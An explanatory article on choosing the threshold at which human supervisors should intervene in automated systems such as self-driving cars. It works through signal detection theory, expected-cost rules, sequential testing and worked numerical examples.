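# When human supervisors should intervene in automated systems: balancing false alarms against missed faults

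## What a supervisor decides, and the two ways to be wrong

In human supervision of automation, a machine performs a task while a person watches it and can stop, correct or replace what it does. Test drivers supervise self-driving cars, control-room operators supervise power stations, and radiologists check the findings of image-reading software. Users of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, approve or refuse steps the agent proposes. Most of the time the system behaves well and the supervisor has nothing to do. When something looks odd, the supervisor has to decide whether that is enough to act on.

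The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines such oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when "professional judgment, established criteria, or legal provisions" indicate that they should. The definition doesn't specify the intervention threshold, which is how strong the evidence of a fault must be for the supervisor to step in. A fault is any behaviour of the system that would cause harm if nobody intervened.

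### Two collisions on El Camino Real

On 14 February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars (the project is now Waymo) was about to turn right off El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. It had moved over to the kerb and stopped at sandbags around a storm drain. After a few vehicles passed, it began to angle back towards the middle of the lane at around 2 mph as a bus approached from behind at 15 mph. According to Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), the software had detected the bus and predicted that it would yield. The test driver, who was watching the bus in the mirror, expected the same, so he let the car continue. About three seconds later, according to the accident report quoted by SiliconANGLE (2016), the car hit the side of the bus. The collision damaged the car's fender, wheel and one sensor. Nobody reported an injury.

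In the Associated Press' *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street* (2016), John Simpson of the group Consumer Watchdog, a critic of the project, said the driver had "failed to step in as he should have". That is hard to dispute in hindsight, since braking lightly would probably have prevented the collision. But when the driver saw the bus in his mirror, he had to decide without knowing whether it would yield. If he had braked for every vehicle that might conceivably not yield, he would have been stuck behind the sandbags for a long time.

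In October 2018, on the same road, another test driver did step in. Waymo's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018) says the car was travelling at about 21 mph in the middle lane when a vehicle on its left began to move over to get round a truck blocking two lanes. The test driver took manual control "out of an abundance of caution" and steered into the right lane, where the car collided with a motorcyclist who had just entered that lane at about 28 mph to overtake. The motorcyclist went to hospital. *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), by Waymo's chief executive, says the software had been tracking both the merging car and the motorcycle, and that in simulation it avoided a collision by slowing down and shifting slightly within its own lane.

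A supervisor can be right or wrong to step in, and right or wrong to hold back, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Supervisor intervenes in time | Supervisor holds back, or acts too late |
|---|---|---|
| **Fault:** harm would follow without an intervention | Justified intervention | Missed fault (the bus, 2016) |
| **No fault:** no harm would follow | False alarm (the motorcycle, 2018, if the simulation is right) | Correct restraint |

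Psychologists call the same four cells hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, while physicians call them true and false positives and negatives. The rows depend on what the system would have done if left alone, not on how the episode ended. The 2018 takeover would still have been a false alarm if the right-hand lane had been empty and everyone had driven home safely.

### Evidence, threshold and sensitivity

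Signal detection theory is the standard account of such decisions. Engineers developed it in the 1950s for electronic signals, and psychologists then adopted it. One of its early uses was to explain why radar operators missed more signals the longer they were on watch, a problem that *The Watching* (Gawron, 2019) traces to the Second World War. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI output.

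A diagram with two bell-shaped curves can show the supervisor's decision. The horizontal axis represents the strength of the evidence that something is wrong, increasing from left to right. The left curve shows how often normal behaviour produces each level of evidence, and the right curve shows the same for faults. The curves overlap because normal behaviour sometimes looks alarming and faults sometimes look harmless. A vertical line marks the threshold, and the supervisor intervenes in every case to its right. The part of the fault curve to the right of the line is the share of faults the supervisor catches, and the part of the normal curve to the right of the line is the share of normal cases that trigger false alarms.

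*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with glaucoma, using eye pressure as the evidence. In the example, readings range from 0 to 40 for healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 for diseased eyes, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. No cut-off within that range avoids mistakes, and moving it reduces one kind only by increasing the other.

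The supervisor's sensitivity is how far apart the two curves are. It is usually measured by d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the peaks divided by the standard deviation, which measures each curve's spread. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, simulate a case in which the normal curve peaks at 40, the fault curve peaks at 60, and both have a standard deviation of 10, so d′ is 2. The error rates below come from those curves, except in the last row, where the fault curve peaks at 70.

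| Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold | Faults missed | False alarms, as a share of normal cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 7% | 31% |
| 2 | 50 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 55 | 31% | 7% |
| 3 | 55 | 7% | 7% |

As long as d′ stays at 2, reducing one type of error increases the other. If faults and normal cases were equally common, supervisors with thresholds of 45 and 55 would both be right 81% of the time, but the first would often stop the system unnecessarily and the second would miss almost a third of faults. Lynn and Barrett therefore warn against judging people by accuracy alone.

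Swets and colleagues give an example with higher stakes. Suppose a radiologist calls for further examination whenever the probability of breast cancer reaches 5%, which catches 80% of cancers and raises false alarms for 20% of healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% might catch 95% of cancers and raise false alarms for 50% of healthy women. That is 15 more detections for every 100 women with cancer and 30 more false alarms for every 100 without. In screening, women without cancer vastly outnumber women with it, so each extra detection would bring far more than two extra false alarms. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how common faults are and how much harm each type of error does. A formula for the best threshold accounts for both.

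Only better evidence reduces both errors at once. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) puts this in an equation. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* first fixes the rate of false alarms that the supervisor may raise, because otherwise the problem is trivial: someone who rejects everything catches every error. The probability of a miss is then

m = Φ(a − b√I)

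where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, a is a number set by the permitted false-alarm rate (1.5 for a rate of 7%), b is the size of the error, and I is the precision of the evidence. The product b√I is simply d′. With a at 1.5, raising d′ from 2 to 3 cuts misses from 31% to 7%, as in the last two rows of the table. Because of the square root, this takes two and a quarter times the precision. In the model, precision is a sum: some baseline evidence, plus the supervisor's skill multiplied by the number of inspection steps, plus whatever an automated checker contributes. The sum assumes that these sources are independent, which is doubtful for a person who has already seen the checker's verdict.

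The system's designers can also make normal behaviour easier for a supervisor to tell apart from faults. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (2018) describes a controller that keeps robots within the range of behaviour a human supervisor would perceive as safe, and reports fewer false alarms as a result.

We can't determine from one collision whether the driver in 2016 had too little sensitivity or too high a threshold. A more sensitive driver, who knew how seldom buses give way, would have treated the same view in the mirror as stronger evidence. A driver with the same beliefs as the 2016 driver but a lower threshold would have braked just in case. To distinguish the two explanations, we would need to look at many decisions by the same person, including the ones where nothing happened.

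The theory simplifies, and Gawron lists objections that the psychologist Donald Broadbent raised in 1971: the curves may not be normal or equally wide, people may be unable to place all their evidence on a single scale, they do not know the true odds attached to each observation, and they are not always rational. The basic diagram also assumes a single look, while a supervisor of a moving car gathers evidence second by second. Someone must also decide what counts as a fault before a supervisor can detect one. Langer and colleagues find this straightforward for inaccurate outputs, but for unfair ones the supervisor first needs a standard of fairness. Gawron concludes that the theory has nonetheless served research well, and its central distinction between how well people can detect faults and how readily they act holds up against most of these objections.

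### Forms of intervention and what a false alarm costs

"Stepping in" covers several different acts, and a needless one can cost anything from a few seconds to a serious injury.

In the mildest form of intervention, the system proposes an action and takes it only if the supervisor approves. A needless refusal delays the action and may lose its benefit, but the supervisor can often reverse the refusal by approving the action a minute later.

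Interruption stops an action that is under way. When Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, it put a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Carrier Management (2025) describes a video in which the monitor pressed a button to stop the car as a delivery truck ahead started backing up. The harm from a needless stop depends on the situation it leaves the system in. A car stopped behind a truck is in little danger, but stopping in fast traffic may leave it worse off than before.

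In a takeover, the supervisor does the task in the system's place, so a false alarm exposes everyone nearby to the supervisor's own mistakes. In the 2018 takeover, the supervisor replaced a manoeuvre that was probably safe with one that injured a motorcyclist. A supervisor at the wheel has more ways to correct an error than one with a stop button, as Electrek (2025) argued when it criticised Tesla for moving its supervisors out of the driver's seat. That extra control helps when the fault is real, but in a false alarm it also lets the supervisor make a dangerous move, such as swerving into the next lane.

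Shutdown withdraws the system from service, and the more machines it covers, the more service is lost. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo suspended freeway driving across the country in November 2026, after California had banned its cars from the state's freeways over a string of incidents. The incidents were real, but the suspension also prevented every freeway trip that would have gone well.

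Even within one form of intervention, the harm from a mistake depends on the setting. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) compares a lift door with Auto GCAS, which takes the controls of a military aircraft to keep it from hitting the ground. A needless Auto GCAS activation interrupts a mission, so its designers had to make false alarms very rare before pilots would trust it. The paper treats false alarms from a lift door as tolerable, since passengers can nearly always take the stairs, but failing to detect a person in the doorway as unacceptable. The same reasoning applies to human supervisors, so one supervisor may need several thresholds. Swets and colleagues suggest a similar approach for diagnosis, with a graded set of actions and a separate cut-off for each. A test driver might cover the brake on a faint suspicion, slow down on a moderate one, and change lanes only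 on a strong one.

### The two meanings of "conservative"

Two professions use the word "conservative" in opposite senses, which causes a good deal of confusion. In detection theory, a conservative observer demands strong evidence before saying yes. Gawron calls such a threshold "high or conservative" and associates it with many misses and few false alarms. In *Detection and Discrimination of Auditory Alerts in Single- and Dual-Task Conditions*, Cummins, Lindstead and colleagues (2025) still use the word this way. They had 20 students listen for alert sounds against the noise of a military truck, and called the students' criteria conservative because the students leaned towards not responding.

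Engineers usually call a threshold "conservative" when it makes intervention more likely, whereas a psychologist would call it "liberal". Waymo wrote in *Accelerating the pace of learning* (2017) that "we set our thresholds for disengages conservatively", referring to the moments when a test driver takes manual control. It wanted more disengagements because its engineers could build hundreds of simulated variations from each one. "High" can also be misleading. Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers* described the same policy as "setting the bar for disengagement high", although the cars were meant to hand over control readily.

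The threshold is how strong the evidence must be before the supervisor steps in, so a higher threshold usually means stepping in later.

### Why a false alarm is hard to recognise

When a supervisor does nothing, the outcome shows whether that was correct. Either no harm follows, or there is damage and an accident report. It is harder to judge an intervention, because there is usually no accident afterward whether it was justified or a false alarm. For example, the video of the Tesla in Austin doesn't show whether the car would have stopped for the delivery truck by itself, because the monitor pressed the button.

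Cummins and colleagues decided in advance which intervals would contain a sound, so they could score every response as a hit or a false alarm. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to find out whether there was really a fault. Gawron reports that telling operators how many signals they missed and how many false alarms they raised helps keep their detection from declining over a watch, but she lists this among the remedies that are hard to put into practice. Without it, a missed fault may still bring a public rebuke like Simpson's, while a needless stop mostly passes without comment. A supervisor who learns only from such feedback has reason to lower their threshold for intervening, whether or not the system's faults justify it.

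Some interventions can be checked afterwards. When a lift door reopens, anyone can see whether a person was standing in the doorway, and a proposal that a supervisor has refused can still go to a second reviewer. With a moving car, the situation changes within seconds, so engineers can only simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened, a method known as counterfactual replay. The judgement that the 2018 takeover was a false alarm rests on one such simulation, which Waymo ran on its own software.

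## Calculating where the threshold should lie

The usual way to choose an intervention threshold is to minimise the average cost of the supervisor's mistakes. This takes three numbers: the cost of a false alarm (C_FA), the cost of a missed fault (C_M), and the fault rate (p), the share of actions in which a fault occurs. The two costs must be in the same unit, such as money or minutes of delay.

### The expected-cost rule

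Suppose a supervisor has looked at the evidence and puts the probability of a fault at q. Intervening is a mistake if the system was behaving normally, so its expected cost is (1 − q) × C_FA. Holding back is a mistake if there was a fault, so its expected cost is q × C_M. Intervening is cheaper when

q × C_M > (1 − q) × C_FA

which rearranges to

q > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the supervisor should step in when a fault is more likely than not. If a missed fault is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the supervisor should step in when the probability of a fault is above 1/51, or about 2%.

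Each cost is how much worse the wrong choice is than the right one in the same situation. Gawron's longer formula makes this explicit by adding the value of correct restraint to the cost of a false alarm, and the value of a justified intervention to the cost of a miss. *Act or Escalate?* (DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives the same rule in a different form, for language models that either act on their own prediction or pass the case to a person. Every case passed on costs some labour, whether or not the model was wrong, and the model should pass it on when the probability of an error exceeds the labour cost divided by the cost of an error. The two rules match because a justified referral also uses labour, so C_M is the cost of an error minus the labour cost.

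*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) gives the example of a control room that oversees milk containers. When the system signals that a container is empty, the operator can start cleaning it or inspect it first. A needless inspection costs 750 shekels, and cleaning a container that still holds milk costs 5,040. By the rule above, the operator should inspect only if the probability that milk remains is higher than 750/5,790, or 13%. When the operator agreed with the signal, that probability was 0.003%. The signal was so reliable that cleaning was the better choice even when the operator suspected a mistake, so the best policy was never to intervene.

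### From probability to evidence

The probability q depends on how common faults are and on what the supervisor sees. Bayes' rule combines the two:

q / (1 − q) = [p / (1 − p)] × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often faults produce this evidence than normal behaviour does. Putting this into the expected-cost rule gives a threshold for the evidence itself. The supervisor should intervene when the likelihood ratio exceeds

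β = [(1 − p) / p] × [C_FA / C_M]

The threshold depends first on how rare faults are. If normal actions outnumber faults by 99 to 1, and a missed fault is as harmful as a false alarm, intervention is justified only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely to appear during a fault as during normal behaviour. If a missed fault is more harmful than a false alarm, weaker evidence is enough.

To find this threshold on the diagram with two bell curves, measure the evidence x in standard deviations from the peak of the normal curve. The fault curve then peaks at d′. For two bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at x is d′x − d′²/2. Setting this equal to ln β and solving for x gives

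x = d′/2 + ln β / d′

The point d′/2 is halfway between the peaks, where the curves cross. The threshold lies there if β is 1, further right if faults are rare or false alarms have serious consequences, and further left if missed faults have serious consequences. Lynn and Barrett recommend including these consequences because signal detection theory can then model the best decision as well as describe the decisions people make.

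### An example with 10,000 actions

In a hypothetical system that takes 10,000 actions, 1% of the actions are faults. Each missed fault counts as a loss of 50, and each false alarm as a loss of 1. The supervisor's sensitivity (d′) is 2.

There are 100 faults and 9,900 normal actions. The formula for β gives 99 × 1/50 = 1.98, so the threshold is 2/2 + ln(1.98)/2 = 1.34 standard deviations above the peak of the normal curve. About 9% of the normal curve lies above the threshold, which means 890 false alarms. About 74% of the fault curve also lies above it, so the supervisor catches 74 faults and misses 26. The total cost is about 2,170. The table compares this with three other policies.

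| Policy | Faults caught | False alarms | Share of interventions justified | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 0 | 0 | – | 5,000 |
| Intervene if a fault is more likely than not | 10 | 5 | 67% | 4,520 |
| Intervene if the probability of a fault exceeds 2% (expected-cost rule) | 74 | 890 | 8% | 2,170 |
| Always intervene | 100 | 9,900 | 1% | 9,900 |

Under the best policy, only 8% of interventions concern a real fault, which is about twelve false alarms for every fault caught. The share is low because normal actions are much more common than faults. The supervisor intervenes in 9% of the 9,900 normal actions, or 891, and in 74% of the 100 faults, or 74. The interventions are still worthwhile because twelve false alarms cost 12 in total, while missing the fault would have cost 50. A log of mostly needless interventions therefore doesn't show that the supervisor intervenes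 too readily.

The log of a supervisor who waits until a fault is more likely than not looks much better because two thirds of the interventions are justified, but 90 faults get through and the total cost is more than twice as high. Counting only the faults caught is the opposite mistake, because it makes a supervisor who always intervenes look perfect. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, warns that a test that scores only the errors they catch rewards suspicion. It recommends placing true but surprising statements among the errors and also counting how many of the true statements people wrongly change.

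The 8% is an average over all interventions, including those based on very strong evidence. At the threshold, only about 2% of interventions are justified, and the expected loss is the same whether the supervisor steps in or holds back. If the weakest evidence on which a supervisor acts indicated a real fault 8% of the time, the threshold would be too high.

Better evidence would reduce the total cost more than any change in the threshold. If d′ were 3 and the costs stayed the same, the best threshold would catch 90 faults with about 420 false alarms, and the total cost would fall from 2,170 to about 920.

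### When stepping in can fail or do harm

So far the example has assumed that a timely intervention always prevents the harm. If it works with probability s and otherwise leaves the harm unchanged, the threshold becomes C_FA / (C_FA + s × C_M). If interventions work half the time, the threshold in the example rises from 2% to 3.8%. The supervisor then steps in on 62 of the 100 faults, prevents harm in 31 cases, and raises about 450 false alarms. The threshold rises even though more faults end badly, because each intervention prevents less harm on average and a needless one costs as much as before.

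A supervisor who takes over may also do the task badly. *Pyramid MoA* (2026) gives a formula that accounts for this kind of risk in a different setting, where a system passes difficult questions from a first tier of AI models to a stronger model that can also be wrong. Passing a question on is worthwhile when the probability that the first answer is wrong exceeds the stronger model's own failure rate by more than the cost of passing it on divided by the value of a correct answer.

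A supervisor who would fail at the task 5% of the time after taking over should add five percentage points to the threshold. If each takeover does 1 unit of harm and a bad outcome does 50, the threshold is 2% + 5% = 7%. At that threshold, the supervisor in the 10,000-action example would take over in only about half of the faults and would make about 220 needless takeovers. As a bad outcome becomes more harmful, the 2% shrinks towards zero, but the 5% stays the same. A supervisor should therefore never take over from a system that is less likely to fail at that moment than the supervisor is, however serious a failure would be. A stop button that reliably leaves the system in a safe state doesn't require the same addition to the threshold.

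If help is fallible and asking for it carries a high penalty, the best policy may be never to ask. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that has failed at a task and can either attempt a repair based on its own diagnosis or first ask a person one question. The person's answer is correct 80% of the time, uninformative 15% and wrong 5%. If the penalty for asking is 1 unit, the robot should ask whenever the probability that its diagnosis is right is below 82%. The cut-off falls to 59% at a penalty of 3 and to 24% at 6, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

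The same reasoning can determine whether a person should be the one to respond at all. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, compare a human and an automatic device by their expected value. The method needs the probabilities of misses and false alarms for each, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. If m is the share of faults a responder misses and f the share of normal cases in which it raises a false alarm, the expected cost per action is

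p × m × C_M + (1 − p) × f × C_FA

and the responder with the lower figure should have the job.

Suppose an automatic cut-out misses 10% of faults and needlessly stops 20% of normal actions. In the 10,000-action example, it would cost 2,480, compared with 2,170 for the human supervisor, so the supervisor is the better choice. If the fault rate were 2%, the cut-out would cost 2,960 and the supervisor 3,140, even with the supervisor using the best threshold for that rate. The better choice therefore depends on the fault rate as well as on how good each responder is.

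This comparison leaves out timing, and some interventions become dangerous if they come late. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a mathematical analysis of engine-failure warnings during aircraft take-off. The standard rule is to abort below a speed called V1 and to continue once the aircraft has reached it. The warning may be false, the pilot may misread the situation, and the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the problem, decide and start braking. Inagaki compared the expected losses and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always make the decision. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1. Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate, because a correct decision to abort is of little use after the aircraft has passed V1.

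### How much errors in the inputs matter

The formulas are simple, but their inputs often aren't available. There is no reliable estimate of a new system's fault rate, and an old system's rate may have changed since anyone last measured it.

Moderate errors in estimating the fault rate raise the total cost only slightly, because the position of the threshold depends on the logarithm of β. If the supervisor in the example assumes a fault rate of 1% and the true rate is 2%, the total cost is about 9% higher than it would be with the best threshold. If the true rate is 10% or 0.1%, the total cost is roughly two and a half times as high as necessary. It is therefore worth finding out whether faults occur once in a hundred actions or once in a thousand, but distinguishing 1% from 1.2% makes little difference. The same holds for the cost ratio, which enters β in the same way.

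The supervisor's estimate of q can also be biased. DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected cost rises with the size of a systematic bias in either direction. In their experiments, they gave language models an accuracy figure for each case and scored them as if a wrong action cost four times as much as asking a person, so a model should have asked whenever its accuracy was below 75%. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, chose correctly 62% of the time, and 64% when the researchers told it the cost ratio. After they trained it on worked examples that calculated the expected cost step by step, it was almost always right. When they then withheld the accuracy figure, its score fell to about 84%, because the model applied the rule it had learned to estimates it had made up.

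The harm from a false alarm can be harder to estimate than it looks, because a supervisor dealing with one is unavailable for anything else. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an AI agent that needs a piece of information and can either search for it or ask a busy human, with a penalty for taking up the human's attention. In its example, the agent should ask at once if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. A fortyfold increase in the penalty therefore delays the question by only six searches.

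Faults also differ in how much harm they do. In *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock object to the sharp division between faults and normal behaviour, using air traffic control as an example. In low-altitude cruise flight, two aircraft are formally in conflict if they come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. But a controller with many climbing and descending aircraft may treat a gap of 8 miles as urgent, while one watching level flight may be relaxed about 6. They propose scoring each event from 0 to 1 by the degree to which it is a fault. The expected-cost rule can handle graded faults too. The supervisor adds up the possible harms, each weighted by its probability, rather than multiplying one probability by one cost, and steps in if intervening would reduce the total by more than it costs.

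The most serious objection is that some harms, such as a death or an unjust decision about someone's life, are hard to weigh numerically. People who refuse to assign weights still choose a threshold, however, and the formula can be used to calculate the weights their choice implies. In the example from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who orders further examination at a 5% probability of cancer acts as if a missed cancer were 19 times as bad as a needless examination. At 2%, the ratio is 49. Patients and doctors may find it easier to argue about this ratio than about the threshold, though the calculation doesn't show which ratio is right.

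### Limiting the share of missed faults

An organisation can also set a maximum share of faults that it is willing to miss, then choose the threshold that gives the fewest false alarms within that limit. To do this, it needs to know what faults look like to the supervisor, which it can learn by testing the supervisor on planted faults. It doesn't need to know the fault rate or the costs.

In the 10,000-action example, a 10% limit on missed faults puts the threshold at 0.72. The supervisor catches 90 faults and raises about 2,340 false alarms. Someone who thought a missed fault was 174 times as bad as a false alarm would choose the same threshold, so the limit still implies a weighting of the two errors, though nobody has stated it. Lowering the limit to 1% increases the false alarms to about 6,220. That is about 430 more false alarms for each additional fault caught, which is hard to defend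 if a missed fault is really only 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

Such a limit makes more sense for catastrophic harms. *Removable Defects* (2026) derives the same cost-based threshold as above, but adds that surviving fatal events requires the miss rate to fall at least in proportion to their severity, so an event ten times as severe allows at most a tenth of the misses. It calculates that the cost of detection grows only with the logarithm of the severity. That helps an organisation that can pay for more evidence, but not one whose supervisor cannot improve on a d′ of 2.

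A limit can also leave costs unchanged. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* models an organisation that decides how much human checking skill to keep for when its automated checker is out of action. Requiring people to catch at least half of all errors during such outages added no cost with either of the two less informative automated checkers. With the most informative checker, the cheapest policy let human skill decline, and the requirement raised costs by about 15%.

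If the supervisor's time is scarce, the organisation can instead set a maximum false-alarm rate and catch as many faults as possible within it. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, plots miss rates for the selection of low-risk airline passengers with the false-positive rate fixed and d′ varying. In the 10,000-action example, a limit of 2% of normal actions allows about 200 false alarms and catches 48 faults.

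### Preparing for the worst case

A more cautious way to deal with an unknown fault rate is to choose the threshold with the lowest worst-case expected cost across all possible fault rates, which statisticians call the minimax rule. For any threshold, a graph of expected cost against the fault rate is a straight line. It starts at C_FA times the false-alarm rate, where there are no faults, and ends at C_M times the miss rate, where every action is a fault. Moving the threshold lowers one end and raises the other, so the worst-case cost is lowest when the two ends are equal and the line is flat.

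In the example, this happens at a threshold of −0.26, which is below the peak of the normal curve. The supervisor misses 1.2% of faults and intervenes in 60% of normal actions. The total cost is about 6,010 whatever the fault rate. At the actual rate of 1%, that is worse than never intervening, which costs 5,000. The rule protects against a fault rate of about 20%, and few organisations would keep running a system with that many faults. A supervisor who took worst-case reasoning even more literally, and tried to avoid the worst possible outcome in each single case, would intervene every time.

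The rule is much more useful if the organisation can set an upper bound on the fault rate. If the rate in the example could be anything up to 2%, the worst case is 2%, and the supervisor should use the best threshold for that rate. TU Berlin's *The Bayes Decision Rule* has an interactive graph of expected cost against the threshold, where readers can vary the fault rate and the two costs to see how the lowest point moves.

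| Rule | Threshold | Faults caught | False alarms | Total cost at a 1% fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | 1.34 | 74 | 890 | 2,170 |
| False alarms in at most 2% of normal actions | 2.05 | 48 | 200 | 2,810 |
| At most 10% of faults missed | 0.72 | 90 | 2,340 | 2,840 |
| Worst case, fault rate up to 2% | 0.99 | 84 | 1,595 | 2,380 |
| Worst case, any fault rate | −0.26 | 99 | 5,950 | 6,010 |

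A supervisor who trusts the 2% ceiling more than the 1% estimate has reason to prefer a threshold of 0.99. Compared with the threshold that is best at a 1% fault rate, it costs about 210 more if the rate is 1% and about 290 less if the rate is 2%.

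## Choosing the moment: step in early or wait for more evidence

The calculations so far assume that the supervisor looks once and then decides whether to intervene. A test driver who sees a bus in the mirror can also watch it for another half second before deciding. Waiting brings more evidence, but it uses up the time in which an intervention would still work.

Suppose each second of watching gives a d′ of 1 and the evidence from each second is independent. Then d′ grows with the square root of the time, reaching 2 after four seconds and 3 after nine. In the 10,000-action example, raising d′ from 2 to 3 cut the total cost from 2,170 to 920. That reduction assumes an intervention after nine seconds works as well as one after four. If fewer than about 72% of the later interventions still prevented the harm, the supervisor would do better to decide after four seconds.

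### Wald's sequential test

The mathematician Abraham Wald worked out how long to keep looking. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis had brought him a captain's complaint that ordnance tests went on for thousands of rounds after an experienced officer could have seen the result. In Wald's test, the observer updates the likelihood ratio after each observation, multiplying it by the ratio for the new evidence, and compares the result with two boundaries. For a supervisor, the choices are:

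- at or above the upper boundary A, intervene;
- at or below the lower boundary B, treat the behaviour as normal;
- anywhere between them, keep watching.

The boundaries follow from the error rates the supervisor will tolerate. If m is the share of faults missed and f the share of normal cases that cause a false alarm, then approximately

A = (1 − m) / f and B = m / (1 − f)

With both error rates at 10%, the threshold for stepping in (A) is a likelihood ratio of 9, and the threshold for dismissing the worry (B) is 1/9. If an alarming glance is three times as likely during a fault as during normal behaviour, two in a row are enough to step in. If a reassuring glance is three times as likely during normal behaviour as during a fault, two in a row are enough to dismiss the worry. One glance of each kind cancel out.

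Wald's test saves time on the easy cases. TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* points out that a test with a fixed number of observations wastes most of them when the first few are decisive. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. In the example above, a supervisor who treats both errors as equally bad and always watches for four seconds gets 16% of cases wrong. Wald's test achieves the same error rate in an average of 2.3 seconds, and it matches the 7% error rate of a nine-second look in an average of 4.6 seconds. When the evidence stays ambiguous, however, the test can take longer than the fixed look.

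Supervisors can seldom dismiss a concern permanently, because a bus that has slowed down may speed up again. When the evidence reaches the lower boundary, they therefore have to start a new test. A more serious problem is that supervisors often have to decide by a deadline, which Wald's test does not include.

### Why the boundary should fall as time runs out

If a missed fault is again 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the 2% threshold is right for the last chance to act. If there is time for another look, waiting has an extra benefit, because the supervisor may learn that the case is harmless and avoid a false alarm.

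The table shows the best boundaries, assuming that each further glance looks alarming in 90% of faults and 10% of normal cases, and that intervening works equally well at any time up to the deadline.

| Glances left before the deadline | Step in if the probability of a fault exceeds |
|---|---|
| 3 | 94% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 0 | 2% |

To get the 15%, let q be the probability of a fault before the last glance. Stepping in at once has an expected loss of 1 − q. Looking once more misses a tenth of faults, which adds 0.1 × 50 × q, and raises a false alarm in a tenth of normal cases, which adds 0.1 × (1 − q). The expected losses are equal when q is about 15%. A supervisor who used the 2% boundary from the start would often step in when another glance would have reassured them, while keeping to 94% until the end would let faults through even when they were more likely than not.

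Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing Under Stochastic Deadlines*, showed that the best boundary falls steadily for a large class of deadlines, including ones whose exact time the observer doesn't know. In their model, the boundary falls more steeply when the deadline comes sooner on average or is more uncertain, according to *Time-varying decision boundaries* (Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues, 2017). A driver who can't tell how well the tyres will grip faces this kind of uncertain deadline.

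Without a deadline, the boundary (the amount of evidence required to decide) need not fall over time. Malhotra and colleagues modelled a series of decisions of varying difficulty, where the aim was to earn as much as possible per unit of time. If some cases were so hard that further watching revealed almost nothing, the best boundary fell, because a long stretch of ambiguous evidence suggested one of those cases and the time was better spent on the next decision. With only easy and moderately hard cases, it stayed level or rose. A supervisor whose machine is safely stopped therefore has no general reason to accept weaker evidence as time passes.

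People seem to lower their boundaries under time pressure. In the experiment in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, people required less evidence as each decision went on, and this requirement fell faster when the penalty for deliberating was larger. The pattern was close to the best policy, though its shape varied from person to person. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* applies the same idea to drivers turning left across traffic. In its model, a driver needs less evidence to decide whether to go or stay as the time until the oncoming car arrives gets shorter.

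### A car approaching a stopped obstacle

A self-driving car is travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) towards a stopped obstacle. Its supervisor needs 1 second to respond and can then brake at 6 m/s². The car covers 20 metres during the response and another 33 metres while braking (v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the braking rate). The supervisor must therefore decide whether to brake by the time the obstacle is about 53 metres away.

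If the system normally brakes at 3 m/s², it starts braking at about 67 metres. The supervisor has the 13 metres between those points, or about 0.7 seconds, to notice that it has not started. That is very little time, but an alert supervisor with a foot over the brake might manage it.

If the system normally brakes at 4 m/s², it starts braking 50 metres from the obstacle, and the supervisor has to decide before that. At 53 metres, a working system and a broken one look the same. A supervisor who waits until 50 metres and notices at once that the car isn't braking will hit the obstacle at about 6 m/s. If noticing takes another 0.3 seconds, the impact is at about 11 m/s.

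The supervisor of the harder-braking system can prevent a collision only by braking for every obstacle, including those the system was about to stop for. The supervisor has nothing to observe and must decide from the fault rate alone. Under the 50-to-1 weighting, the supervisor should brake every time if the system fails at more than 2% of obstacles, and never otherwise. If it fails at one in a thousand, braking every time causes 999 false alarms for each fault, while never braking provides no protection.

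In general, the time available for watching is

v/2 × (1/a_system − 1/a_supervisor) − response time

where the two a's are the rates at which the system and the supervisor brake. In this example, any system that brakes harder than 3.75 m/s² leaves no time. The formula also has a surprising consequence for speed. With the system braking at 3 m/s², the supervisor has 1.5 seconds at 30 m/s but has to decide before the system acts at 10 m/s. The difference between a gentle and a hard stop shrinks with the square of the speed, while the distance covered during the response shrinks only in proportion to it. Slower collisions do less harm, but they can be harder for a supervisor to prevent.

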